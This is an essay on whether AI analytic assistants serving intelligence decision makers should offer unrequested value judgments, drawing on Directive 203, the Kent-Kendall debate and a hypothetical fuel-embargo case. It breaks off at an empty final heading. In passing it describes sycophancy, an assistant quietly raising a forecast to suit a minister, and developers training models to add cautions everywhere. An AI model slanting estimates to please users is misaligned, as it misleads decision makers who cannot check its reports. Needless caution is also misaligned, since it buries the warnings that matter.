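# When AI Analytic Assistants Should Offer Value Judgments to Decision Makers

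## Analysts, decision makers and their AI assistants

Intelligence analysts turn incomplete information about other countries and groups into assessments that help officials decide what to do. AI systems now do some of this work. An AI analytic assistant is an AI system that gathers or summarizes information, makes forecasts, or drafts analysis for a decision maker, the person who has the authority to act and the responsibility for the result. Whoever sets up such an assistant has to decide whether it should only describe and forecast, or also raise moral and other value concerns that nobody asked about. The profession's rule for human analysts, which is older than the technology, is that they inform the decision and somebody else makes it.

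### What analysts do and who reads them

Analysts start with intercepted calls, satellite photographs, agents' reports and foreign news, much of it incomplete and some of it contradictory. Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who briefed the US vice president, writes in *What They Want to Hear* that "a secret is just data until someone explains what it means." In Curlee's account, analysts combine the new material with what the government already knows, explain what is happening, work out what is likely to happen next, and then give the result to someone with the power to act.

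The CIA's public page on its *Directorate of Analysis*, the agency's analytic branch, lists the main products. The World Intelligence Review, an electronic daily, goes to senior foreign and security policy officials, the military and Congress. The President's Daily Brief, to which other US agencies also contribute, goes only to the president, the vice president and a small group of officials the president picks. Analysts also write memos that answer specific questions, often before a policy meeting. Of these products, the memo is most like an AI assistant's answer, because it responds to a question from someone with a decision to make.

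Decision makers depend on their analysts more than newspaper readers depend on reporters. A minister cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says in the article *AI and Expertise* that decision makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. This works only if they can trust the service's reports, because they can seldom check them.

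### Informing a decision and making it

The CIA states on its website, "We do not make policy or policy recommendations." *Action Memorandum* (2009), an essay in The American Interest on how analysts and decision makers get along, likewise says that intelligence is meant "to inform policy, not to prescribe it."

One reason analysts leave policy choices to decision makers is responsibility. A president can dismiss a minister who chooses badly, and voters can dismiss the president, but nobody elected the analyst. The other reason is trust. An analyst who argues for a policy acquires a stake in it, and so has a motive to slant the next forecast to make the policy look sound. Since readers can't inspect the evidence firsthand, even a suspicion of slanting makes everything the analyst writes afterwards less valuable to them.

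Analysis can still hurt a policy. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, the senior analytic body of the US agencies, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee, who relayed the request, recalls that the question matched almost word for word the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The council concluded that the Venezuelan president had not directed the gang to come. It made no recommendation, but its conclusion undercut the administration's case in court.

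Curlee borrows an image from the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who calls the boundary between analysts and policymakers a semipermeable membrane. Questions and information pass through it freely, but an analyst who advocates a policy violates the boundary, and so does a policymaker who tries to influence an analyst's conclusion. Sherman Kent and Willmoore Kendall were already disputing in 1949 how close analysts should be to policymakers. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, warned against too much distance because officials won't read analysis that ignores the questions in front of them.

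### Directive 203

The US agencies have put the rule in writing. In 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the false assessment that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law requiring objective, timely analysis based on all available sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, implements this requirement through Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced one from 2007.

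To be objective under the directive, analysts must be aware of their own assumptions, use reasoning techniques that reveal bias, and consider alternative perspectives and contrary information. They must also be independent of political considerations, which means they may not shape an assessment to promote an audience, an agenda or a policy viewpoint, or let a preference for a particular policy influence their conclusions. Their analysis must arrive in time to be acted on, draw on all relevant sources, and meet nine detailed standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods.

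One of the nine standards requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions, which are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and from their judgments, which are the conclusions they draw. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what changes if it proves wrong. "Judgment" here means a conclusion about how things are or will be. The directive has no category for claims about what is good, bad or worthwhile, so an analyst can include one in an ordinary analytic sentence without violating the letter of this standard.

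Another of the nine deals with uncertainty, and it contains the best-known part of the directive, a table that ties words to percentages.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
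| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of the two sets of terms. ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets, and they must add a disclaimer if they do. They must also distinguish likelihood, the chance that an event occurs, from confidence, which is how well the sources and reasoning support that estimate. A sentence that gives a confidence level must not also give a likelihood, since a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

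The bands are so wide that a 21 percent chance and a 44 percent chance are both "unlikely", though an official might well act differently on the two. Analysts also don't always use the table. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, suggests they rarely do, and calls the tool restrictive and cumbersome because much of the best work is a quick email or phone call. Training in the standards has been patchy too. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that new analysts at US Cyber Command and three military intelligence centers got none during the COVID-19 pandemic.

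The 2015 text is still in use. The technical amendments since then are mostly administrative. One requires agency heads to ensure that analysts train in the standards every year. Another strengthened the role of the analytic ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias and politicization. The Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an outside list of the published directives, shows no replacement, and ODNI's official list still includes number 203. The outside list also shows a separate directive on artificial intelligence, number 505, from January 2025.

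This could change quickly. Curlee points out that a director can rewrite the directive. Jay Clayton took the oath as the new director on August 3, 2026, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Anyone who builds an assistant around the 2015 text should check that it is still in force.

### AI "coworkers" at the CIA

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, publicly described the AI "coworkers" that the agency wants inside the platforms its analysts already use. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes him as saying, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts." He said it would help them draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. It would also sort incoming material and flag trends for a human to review. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*,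 a fuller version of the same report, adds that humans would stay in the process.

Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of that report differ on human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says there was none. Defense One's account is safer to rely on because it claims less. It attributes to Ellis only the statement that the agency used AI to generate the report, so a person could still have chosen the question or corrected the draft.

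Ellis expects AI coworkers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. Within a decade, he said, the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

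An assistant that drafts key judgments does more than clerical work, because it makes the first choice about which findings go at the top, which go further down and which are left out. Directive 203 requires the main message up front, so a busy official reads the key judgments first and sometimes reads nothing else. An analyst can overrule the assistant's choice but may not do so often. Pfaff warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

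Software that checks drafts against the tradecraft standards in Directive 203 will look for what is in the directive, which has nothing specific on value judgments. The directive also isn't fully up to date on AI. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the newer directive on AI closes only part of this gap, and that the standards should also cover the data that goes into an AI system, the prompts analysts give it and their reasons for choosing one model over another.

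Who should set an assistant's limits is also in dispute. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools, and Anthropic went to court. Defense One reports that Ellis, in his April speech, warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what the agency does with AI, though he didn't name the company. That dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, but developers also write rules for how their models should behave, and those rules can shape what ends up in a draft.

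### The embargo case

In a hypothetical case, a minister considering a fuel embargo against a hostile government asks an AI analytic assistant whether the embargo will bring that government to talks within six months. The assistant puts the chance at 25 percent. While analyzing the effects of a fuel shortage, it also finds that hospitals in the target country would probably lose power, which the minister did not ask about.

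A description is a statement of what is or was the case, such as how much fuel the country imports now. An estimate is a judgment about an uncertain fact or future event, with its likelihood stated. The 25 percent is an estimate, and so is the finding about hospitals. In the directive's vocabulary talks are "unlikely" and the loss of power is "likely". (A draft that called the first "unlikely" and the second "probable" would mix the two sets of terms and need a disclaimer.)

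A value judgment is a claim about what is good, bad, acceptable or worth its drawbacks. Two examples are "a one-in-four chance of talks does not justify cutting power to hospitals" and "a one-in-four chance is well worth taking". More data on fuel stocks could change the one-in-four estimate but could not settle which of these judgments is right.

Politicization is the distortion of analysis to suit a policy, a party or a person, whether because of pressure from above or the analyst's own preferences. Curlee describes a crude example from Baghdad in March 2005, when a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks before a call with the president. An assistant could distort the embargo forecast less visibly by moving its figure from 25 to 40 percent because the minister seems to want the embargo, while leaving the word "unlikely" in the memo.

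An assistant is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it gives a hundred events a 25 percent chance each, about twenty-five should occur. One embargo can't show whether the assistant is well calibrated, because even if talks begin, that doesn't prove 25 percent was too low.

Independence of judgment is the degree to which people reach their views by their own reasoning, so that they don't all share the same errors. It differs from the directive's independence from political consideration. If three of the minister's advisers read the assistant's memo before they form a view, and all three then call talks unlikely, the minister has heard closer to one opinion than three.

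The assistant could give only the 25 percent, add a sentence on the hospitals, or go on to say that the embargo would be wrong. No US directive binds this fictional government, but a US analyst who called the embargo wrong would be promoting a policy viewpoint, which Directive 203 forbids. Whether to include the sentence on hospitals is harder to decide. Under the directive, analysts must address the implications of what they report and should present "all judgments that would be useful to customers". Both requirements favor including the sentence. But whether it is "useful" depends on what the minister cares about and already knows, and the assistant can't tell either from a question about talks.

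## Choosing the adviser's role: Kent and Kendall

Whether the minister should hear about the hospitals depends partly on how much an adviser should know about a decision maker's aims. Two veterans of American intelligence disagreed about that in 1949. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. In *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Davis (1992) calls it probably the most influential book ever written on US intelligence analysis. Willmoore Kendall, a Yale political scientist, reviewed it harshly. Anyone setting up an AI analytic assistant can still choose between the roles they described, though neither includes telling a decision maker that an option is wrong.

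### Kent's service function

Kent spent the war in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. In 1945 the branch moved to the State Department, which divided its scholars among the regional policy offices and put them under the officials they were supposed to inform. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote his book partly to argue against such arrangements.

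In Kent's book, analysts serve the people who set objectives, draft policy, make plans and carry out operations, but don't do these things themselves. They keep those people informed and can point out "the stubborn fact they may be neglecting" without being asked. On request, they also analyze alternative courses of action, but "without indicating choice."

*The Content of Intelligence*, an undated CIA training booklet that abridges Kent's book, includes an example of how analysts choose their facts. An under secretary of state asks Congress for $350 million to continue international relief work, partly in China. Kent wants him to know how many people are starving, whether this happens every year, and whether poor distribution of food is partly to blame. These facts matter because they bear on the official's decision, so his purpose shapes even a purely factual report. Kent adds that knowing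 whether the famine is chronic would help decide if there is "any use trying to feed the Chinese." That decision also depends on a value judgment about whether to feed people who will be hungry again next year.

Kent had several reasons for keeping analysts in a separate organization. If they worked inside policy offices, those offices would borrow them for other work and be slow to give them back. Small urgent questions would crowd out long research. Analysts spread across many offices would stop testing their views against one another's, and their standards would diverge. Kent thought good administration could at least partly fix these problems.

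Kent saw no such fix for his main worry. He argued that people who have to get something done tend to settle on a solution before they know all the relevant facts, and then favor the facts that support it. With time and opposition, their solution hardens into policy, and the analysts who work for them will sometimes defend the policy when they should be examining it. Kent noted that even analysts who didn't work for policymakers split into camps, for example over whether to back Tito in Yugoslavia, and he expected worse from analysts under a policymaker's control. The same example shows that a separate organization doesn't protect analysis from the analysts' own preferences.

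Kent also worried about analysts being too distant from policymakers. Analysts who don't know what a policymaker is trying to do will answer the wrong question, or answer the right one too late. Kent compared them to a road contractor asked, "How hard is it to make a road?" The contractor can't answer until he knows which two points the road will connect, how much traffic it will carry and how heavy the vehicles will be. Even then, he may quote a price the client can't pay, and the two will have to discuss a narrower road or a longer route.

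By Davis's account, Kent's 1949 book treats too much distance between analysts and policymakers as a greater danger than too much closeness. Davis (2003) again reports this view in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. The CIA's training booklet reverses it, calling distance the "lesser danger," so analysts who learned their Kent from the booklet learned a more cautious version. Kent proposed a compromise in which analysts would keep a separate organization and both sides would try "every known device" to get to know each other's work.

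### Kendall's review

Kendall had briefly run the Latin American branch of the CIA's research office. He agreed with Kent that analysts needed guidance from policymakers and weren't getting it on major decisions, but he thought Kent's analysts had the wrong job.

Kendall accused Kent and the heads of US intelligence of a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction" that went back to the surprise at Pearl Harbor. He wrote that intelligence officers were ashamed of failing to tell Secretary of State George Marshall the day and hour of a revolution in Colombia. Kendall thought this was the wrong test of their work. Judging them this way meant treating the future "as a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to the planners, although the planners might be able to change that future.

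Kendall wanted "contingent" predictions rather than "absolute" ones, a distinction he illustrates in a footnote to his review, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949). His example of an absolute prediction is "General DeGaulle will come to power this day six months". De Gaulle, the French wartime leader, was then out of office. A contingent prediction would list the factors that will determine whether and when he comes to power, and explain how outside action could influence each of them.

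In modern notation, an absolute prediction is P(E), the probability of an event E. A contingent prediction is closer to a set of values P(E | A), the probability of E if someone takes action A, with one value for each action being considered. Kendall didn't ask for percentages, and he emphasized how an action would cause its effects more than this notation does.

Kendall also objected to the separation of foreign intelligence from domestic affairs. Kent's researchers had to stop at the three-mile limit, then the edge of US territorial waters, "even when the thread they are following runs right across it." As a result, Kendall complained, their reports considered only the US policy already in effect, because alternatives counted as domestic matters. A forecast of another country's behavior is incomplete if it leaves out what one's own government might do.

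Kendall's last major objection was that Kent's analysts wrote for policy planners inside the bureaucracy. He wanted them to inform "politically responsible laymen", by which he apparently meant congressional leaders in particular, and to improve the mental pictures of the world on which such people act. He took the idea of these pictures from the journalist Walter Lippmann. Kent had also quoted Lippmann, but for his advice to separate the staff that investigates from the staff that executes.

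Kendall wanted analysis to show what policy can influence. The passages that Davis quotes don't ask analysts to make moral judgments, such as whether a goal is right or a tradeoff acceptable. Kendall's view of democracy suggests that he would have left those judgments to officials whom voters can remove, since he wanted knowledge to reach those officials so that they could decide.

### Was there a debate?

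*What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong* (Brown, 2020) describes a postwar argument over intelligence that Kent and Kendall came to define and Kent won. Davis, who served under Kent at the CIA, looked for this debate in Kent's papers and in interviews and found too little evidence to conclude it took place. Kent thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript. The three surviving drafts of the relevant chapter show no major changes, and Kent apparently never answered Kendall's review of the book, although he kept a torn-out copy and mocked one remark in it. Two of Kendall's colleagues couldn't recall him mentioning his views on intelligence. Most public argument at the time was about how to organize a central agency.

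Davis has the better evidence, and his finding matters for AI assistants. If two large camps had fought over how far analysts should go, one could say that the profession considered unasked moral advice in 1949 and rejected it. But Kendall wrote largely alone, and his proposal was a different one. A normative caution, an explicit warning that an option may be wrong or unacceptable, is a third position. Quoting Kendall doesn't support it, and Kent's prestige doesn't refute it, although his rule against indicating a choice counts against a caution that amounts to a veto. (The political scientist Roger Pielke later drew finer distinctions among experts' roles.)

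A defender of normative cautions has to explain why an adviser should offer views of right and wrong to a decision maker who didn't ask for them, and show that the benefit is worth some loss of trust in the adviser's estimates. Kent's stubborn fact helps a little, because it establishes that an adviser may raise a fact unasked, though not that the adviser may also evaluate it.

### From Kent's retreat to Gates

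Kent joined the CIA in 1950 and ran its Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. His doctrine worked fairly well under President Eisenhower, who held regular policy meetings with intelligence estimates in the briefing books. President Kennedy made decisions less formally, and analysts often delivered their work too late. Ray Cline, who headed CIA analysis at the time, compared the Eisenhower years to football, where analysts got a play in every huddle, and the Kennedy years to basketball, where the players never stopped moving.

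Kent had written in 1949 that intelligence "cannot serve if it does not know the doer's mind," but during these years he became more wary of contact with policymakers. He warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" to the policy offices would become advocates and "serve power rather than truth." In his memoirs he seemed proud that he had never bothered to learn where key policymakers stood on the issues his office was assessing. His deputy, Chester Cooper, left to work for Cline largely because he disagreed with Kent about contact with policymakers.

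In lectures after he retired, Kent described how each extreme goes wrong. Warnings fail, he said, when analysts and policymakers are too far apart to trust each other. Forecasts of an adversary's intentions fail when the two groups share an assumption and neither notices new evidence against it. His main example of the second failure was his own office's estimate of September 1962, which concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba, though it did.

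Brown blames the same mistake on separation, arguing that Kent's analysts were too far from policy to see how American actions looked to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kent's explanation is more convincing, even allowing for his interest in defending his office. After the missiles were discovered, he asked Kennedy's four most important advisers on the Soviet Union, and all four admitted that they had believed the estimate. Although Kent's office was formally separate from the policymakers, it shared their assumptions, so closer contact with those four would only have confirmed the error.

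Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, argued for the opposite approach. (Former colleagues accused him in 1991 of having slanted analysis.) Gates had worked on the National Security Council staff, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, and he came back saying that CIA analysts knew how every government worked except their own. He wanted each assessment to explain what its main judgments meant for US policy and, preferably, to identify a threat or an opportunity for the officials reading it. Many analysts resisted. In a course Davis taught in those years, they regularly cited Kent against Gates, although much of what Gates wanted was in Kent's 1949 book.

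Outside the agency, Roy Godson of the Consortium for the Study of Intelligence promoted "opportunities-oriented analysis", which identifies the factors a government can influence to reduce threats or advance its interests. This is close to Kendall's contingent prediction. Davis (1995) writes in *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling* that when a president wants to attempt something analysts think is unlikely to work, the opportunities-oriented approach requires them to point out the long odds and also provide insights that would "shorten those odds." He compares the analyst to a football scout, who helps the coach plan the game rather than predicting the score. He also says that analysts aren't entitled to opinions as such and must support their judgments with evidence and argument. When an official demands a bare prediction, Davis recommends giving an if-then projection and explaining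 what is driving events and which assumptions the forecast depends on.

Davis thinks the doctrines of Kent and Kendall can be combined. Analysts already spend a year or two working in policy offices, and he asks why they couldn't do so for a week or a day when the need is great, provided nobody presents their policy work as an intelligence assessment. The same person can then do both jobs, as long as readers know which kind of work they are reading.

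Policymakers may worry less than analysts do about the two working closely together. Kerbel and Olcott, in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers* (2010), found no sign that early Cold War officials worried about analysts taking over their decisions. They also retell a story from Thomas Fingar, who briefed Secretary of State Madeleine Albright on a Middle Eastern country when he was an intelligence official at the State Department. When she asked him what she should do, he replied that he didn't do policy. She answered that she didn't do analysis and asked again. He still hesitated, so she said that she respected his judgment and wanted to hear it, though she might not follow it. He then suggested a course of action.

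The story supports giving advice when a decision maker insists on it. It is weaker evidence for volunteering advice, because Albright asked three times and knew the man she was asking. Analysts also need the trust of Congress and of rival officials within the same administration, as Davis points out, and those readers may be less pleased than Albright to learn that the analyst helped choose the policy.

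The dispute continues. Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators* (2026), traces Kendall's ideas through Godson's consortium to Paul Wolfowitz, who complained in 1995 that analysts used their special status to hide ignorance and policy bias. Wolfowitz was later a senior Pentagon official during the preparations for the Iraq War, when, in Griffin's view, policy prevailed over independent analysis. Griffin also describes a National Intelligence Council report, revealed by the Washington Post in March 2026, in which the council judged that even a large American assault would be unlikely to remove Iran's entrenched leadership. The administration attacked Iran and declined to say whether the president had heard this assessment first. The council had done what Kent asked of analysts, but his doctrine can't ensure that decision makers read the analysis.

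### Three answers on the embargo

An assistant in Kent's role would give the minister the 25 percent estimate, explain the evidence and probably mention the hospitals. It wouldn't compare the embargo with other measures unless the minister asked, and it wouldn't say whether to go ahead.

"Probably" is needed because Kent's stubborn facts are mostly facts that could upset a policy. The finding clearly qualifies if power cuts in hospitals would turn allied governments against the embargo, but Kent's text offers less guidance if the finding matters only because patients would die. *The Content of Intelligence* lists embargoes among the weapons of economic warfare and tells planners to study an enemy's vulnerabilities before choosing among them. A hospital that depends on imported fuel could appear in that study as a vulnerability.

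An assistant in Kendall's role would break down the 25 percent estimate. Suppose the outcome depends mainly on whether a neighboring country joins the embargo, and the assistant puts the chance of that at 50 percent. If the neighbor joins, the chance of talks is 40 percent, and if it keeps selling fuel, the chance is 10 percent. These average to the original 25 percent, but the minister now knows that winning over the neighbor may be the first step. The assistant should also estimate the chance of talks with no embargo at all. If that is 20 percent, the embargo as planned adds only five percentage points. Since Kendall rejected the three-mile limit, the assistant would also address whether the minister's own parliament is likely to support the embargo for six months.

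Kendall's role carries a greater risk than Kent's of overlooking harm or adding to it. The assistant looks for whatever could change the outcome, so its answer may leave out harm that doesn't affect the chance of talks. Its advice on making talks more likely can also make the harm worse, for example if it recommends closing a smuggling route that supplies fuel for hospital generators.

The same method can include the omitted harm if somebody asks about it. Suppose exempting hospital fuel would lower the chance of talks from 25 to 22 percent. The minister can then decide whether the exemption is worth the three-point drop, without the assistant making a value judgment about the embargo. But no rule in Kendall's review would lead the assistant to calculate that figure, so somebody first has to think the hospitals important enough to examine.

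A normative caution would go further: "Cutting power to hospitals for a one-in-four chance of talks may be unacceptable, whatever its effect on the government." This rests on a view about how to weigh patients' lives against a chance of peace, though it doesn't recommend another policy. A minister who has already considered the hospitals learns no new facts from it. If the minister hasn't considered them, the factual sentence may be enough, and the caution is worth adding only if the minister might miss that sentence's importance.

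### Which arguments apply to a machine?

Some of Kent's reasons for keeping analysts separate from policymakers concern human staff and are much weaker for software. A policy office that borrows an AI assistant doesn't take it away from anyone else, because the agency can run another copy. For the same reason, urgent questions needn't crowd out long-term research.

Kent's main argument applies to AI in a different form. He described people who adopt a solution early and then select facts to suit it. This doesn't require ambition, so an assistant with no career to protect or policy post to seek can do it too. A minister's office can produce the same result by putting its preferred policy in the assistant's instructions and asking for a supporting memo. AI models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which is known as sycophancy.

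An AI assistant's separation from the policy office depends less on its place in the organization chart than on who writes and can change its instructions. If the minister's staff control them, the assistant works for the policy office in Kent's sense, even if an intelligence agency owns the computers. Using one copy of a model to plan the embargo and another to assess the plan provides only partial separation, because the copies can have different instructions but will share any errors that came from their training, much as Kent's analysts and Kennedy's advisers shared an assumption about Cuba.

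Kent's case for guidance applies almost unchanged to AI assistants. A one-line question to an assistant is often as vague as the question to the road contractor, and the assistant can easily ask what the minister is trying to achieve. But secrecy can prevent such guidance. Kent imagined a planner who needs one fact about Java but requests everything about the island, to avoid revealing his plans, and gets a report without the relevant paragraph. A cautious official might question an AI assistant in the same way.

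Kent's lectures on warning were about coups and crises, but they are also relevant to normative cautions. He thought analysts warn too often because they fear missing something, and that each warning takes up its readers' time. Even a minor crisis in a small country could occupy a hundred officials. False alarms also make readers less likely to believe the next warning. An AI assistant's developer may similarly fear blame for a harmful answer and train the model to add cautions freely. If a caution appears in every memo, the minister may skip it in the one where it matters.

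Kendall's contingent predictions suit AI well, since an assistant can work through far more combinations of actions than a human analyst has time for. However, they are harder to check. If the neighboring country joins the embargo, nobody will learn whether 10 percent was the right figure for the case where it stayed out. An assistant with a good record on forecasts that can be checked could still often be wrong about the alternatives it uses to steer the minister's choice.

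Kendall's argument about domestic politics is more troubling when applied to AI assistants. A forecast can be worse if it ignores the minister's own parliament, but an assistant that predicts how legislators will vote can also help the minister manage them. In the 1940s, supporters of a central intelligence agency had a reason to play down its influence on policy, because critics feared it would become powerful enough to threaten democracy. An assistant that serves several ministries could revive that fear.

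The case for leaving decisions to politically responsible people is stronger when the adviser is a machine. Kent joked that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer was probably among the survivors of its charge, and he understood why commanders distrust advice from people who won't bear the consequences of mistakes. An AI assistant faces even fewer consequences than that officer, and voters can't remove it or the company that trained it.

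The argument from trust changes more. An assistant needn't acquire the stake in a policy that a human advocate has. If its forecast stays at 25 percent whether or not it is told to add a caution, this part of the objection to cautions is weaker for machines than for people. An agency can test that by running the same question with and without the instruction, which it can't do with an analyst who has already taken a position. But the minister also has to believe the result, and may still wonder whose values the caution expresses. Albright could judge Fingar's advice by what she knew of him, but a minister may know nothing about the people who decided what an AI assistant should object to.

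## Finding the value judgments in a draft

A minister can recognize a normative caution and ignore it if its source seems doubtful. Value judgments are harder to notice in sentences that look purely factual. An assistant told to "keep to description" can still produce a memo full of them, so someone has to know how to find them.

### Five ways to handle the hospitals

Once the assistant has found that the embargo would probably cut power to hospitals, it can do one of five things with that finding.

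| Form | What the assistant does | In the embargo memo |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Leaves the point out | The 25 percent chance of talks, and nothing on hospitals |
| Value-relevant fact | States a fact because it bears on something people care about | "Hospitals in the target country would probably lose power." |
| Conditional advice | States which option best serves a named goal and leaves the choice of goal to the reader | "If keeping hospitals open comes first, exempt their fuel. If the best chance of talks comes first, don't." |
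| Normative caution | Warns that an option may be wrong or unacceptable, without recommending another | "It may be wrong to risk patients' lives for a one-in-four chance of talks." |
| Recommendation | Tells the reader what to do | "Exempt hospital fuel from the embargo." |

Advice to do nothing is a recommendation too, so "Don't impose the embargo" belongs in the last row.

A recommendation is easy to disguise as conditional advice. "If you care about innocent people, exempt hospital fuel" is phrased as a condition, but no minister would admit to not caring, so in practice it is a recommendation. A useful check is whether a reasonable minister might reject the condition. A reader can also see a value judgment where the assistant has made none. If the minister has already said that hospitals must stay open, "exempt their fuel" only applies that goal.

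Pielke's *The Politicization of Intelligence* quotes a definition that separates intelligence from the advisory function, which "recommends policy rather than merely presenting policy considerations." By that definition, a value-relevant fact is intelligence and a recommendation is advice. Conditional advice and normative cautions fall between the two, which is one reason a rule that analysts should inform and not prescribe doesn't settle how to handle them.

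### Marking up a draft

Suppose the assistant produces this memo:

> The regime imports most of its fuel by sea. An embargo has only a one-in-four chance of bringing it to talks within six months, because extremists in the cabinet oppose any concession. Hospitals would probably lose power. Fortunately, exempting their fuel would lower the chance of talks by just three percentage points. Our shipping faces no significant risk.

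It contains no recommendation and no normative caution. Someone checking it could go through it as follows:

1. Split each sentence into separate claims. The second sentence contains an estimate (one in four), an explanation (opposition in the cabinet) and a label for the opponents.
2. For each claim, ask whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it. If they could, mark it as a value judgment. If more evidence could settle it, mark it as a description or an estimate.
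3. Circle every word that praises, blames or sizes something up, and try replacing it with what the assistant observed or calculated.
4. Beside each factual claim, write why it is in the memo. The sentence about hospitals is there because people care about patients, which makes it a value-relevant fact.
5. Compare the memo with the assistant's working notes and list the findings it left out. A reader can't see silence in a finished memo, so this step requires a record of what the assistant examined.
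6. Wherever the memo dismisses a risk or omits one, write down the probability and the cutoff the assistant used.

The second step alone would catch very little here, because most of the value judgments are single words inside factual claims.

### Loaded words

The CIA's *Style Manual and Writers Guide for Intelligence Publications* (2011) includes a long list of words to watch. The entries for "fortunately", "hopefully" and "mercifully" refer writers to an entry on "subjective words". The manual allows "Free World" only in quotations. It also advises care with "feel", because an official who reads that foreign leaders feel a certain way may conclude that the analyst sympathizes with them. It suggests "calculate" or "estimate" instead.

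The manual's entry on "regime", which the Poetry Foundation quotes, says the word "has a disparaging connotation" and tells writers not to use it for democratically elected governments or, generally, for governments friendly to the United States. The exception for friendly governments introduces a value judgment of its own. If two dictators took power in the same way and treat their citizens equally badly, an analyst may call one government a regime but generally shouldn't use the word for the other if it is friendly to the United States. The analyst could call both "governments". An assistant that learned its vocabulary from such documents could pick up this double standard without being told to take sides.

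"Extremist" is harder to replace. It describes people as far from a middle position, and the writer decides where the middle is. But it may also convey something the minister needs to know, that these cabinet members are unlikely to compromise. The assistant can keep that information by reporting what these members have done: "Three ministers have said publicly that they will reject any concession."

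Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Some argue that such concepts make it impossible to separate facts from values completely. A checker can edit a memo without resolving that dispute. The test is whether the plainer wording loses a fact. A checker could replace "massacre" with "soldiers killed forty unarmed villagers" and lose nothing. "Soldiers carried out an operation in the village" omits the deaths, and wording that bland can slant a memo as much as harsh wording can.

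### Selection and emphasis

A memo can be slanted even if every word is neutral and every number is correct. Exempting hospital fuel from the embargo would lower the chance of talks from 25 to 22 percent, which the draft describes as "just three points". The chance with no embargo is 20 percent, so an assistant could equally well write that the exemption would give up more than half of what the embargo adds. The first wording makes the loss look smaller than the second does. Giving all three percentages lets the minister see both comparisons.

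Pielke cites the science policy scholar Dan Sarewitz, who more than 20 years ago described an "excess of objectivity" in environmental disputes. So much sound research exists on a subject like climate change that people with opposing values can each assemble legitimate findings to support their position. More research may not end such a dispute, because it gives every side more to select from. An AI assistant can search far more material than a human analyst, so it can put together a well-sourced case for almost any policy.

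Selection begins before the assistant starts writing. The minister chose to ask about talks within six months, and the answer might have been different for two years. The assistant chose to examine hospitals and tankers, and perhaps not farms or water pumps. Such choices are unavoidable because nobody can investigate everything, but if the memo lists what the assistant examined, the minister can at least ask about the farms.

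### Rudner and inductive risk

The draft ends with a finding of "no significant risk" to shipping. Suppose the assistant's notes give a 15 percent chance that the target government will respond to the embargo by seizing tankers. Whether that chance is significant depends on how bad a seizure would be and how much trouble a needless warning would cause.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found the same problem in science generally. He focused on accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which scientists can't avoid as scientists, because he thought the usual arguments for the presence of values in science were weak. Those arguments are that scientists choose which problems to study, to which one can reply that the choice comes before the science begins, and that scientists have prejudices, which a good scientist tries to keep out.

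Rudner argues that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. We demand a lot of evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they set a significance level. At the 5 percent level, they accept a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the common levels.

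Intelligence analysts face a lot of inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Joseph Nye, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, wrote that on crucial international issues there is "often enough evidence to indict, rarely enough to convict" (quoted in Pielke).

### When to warn

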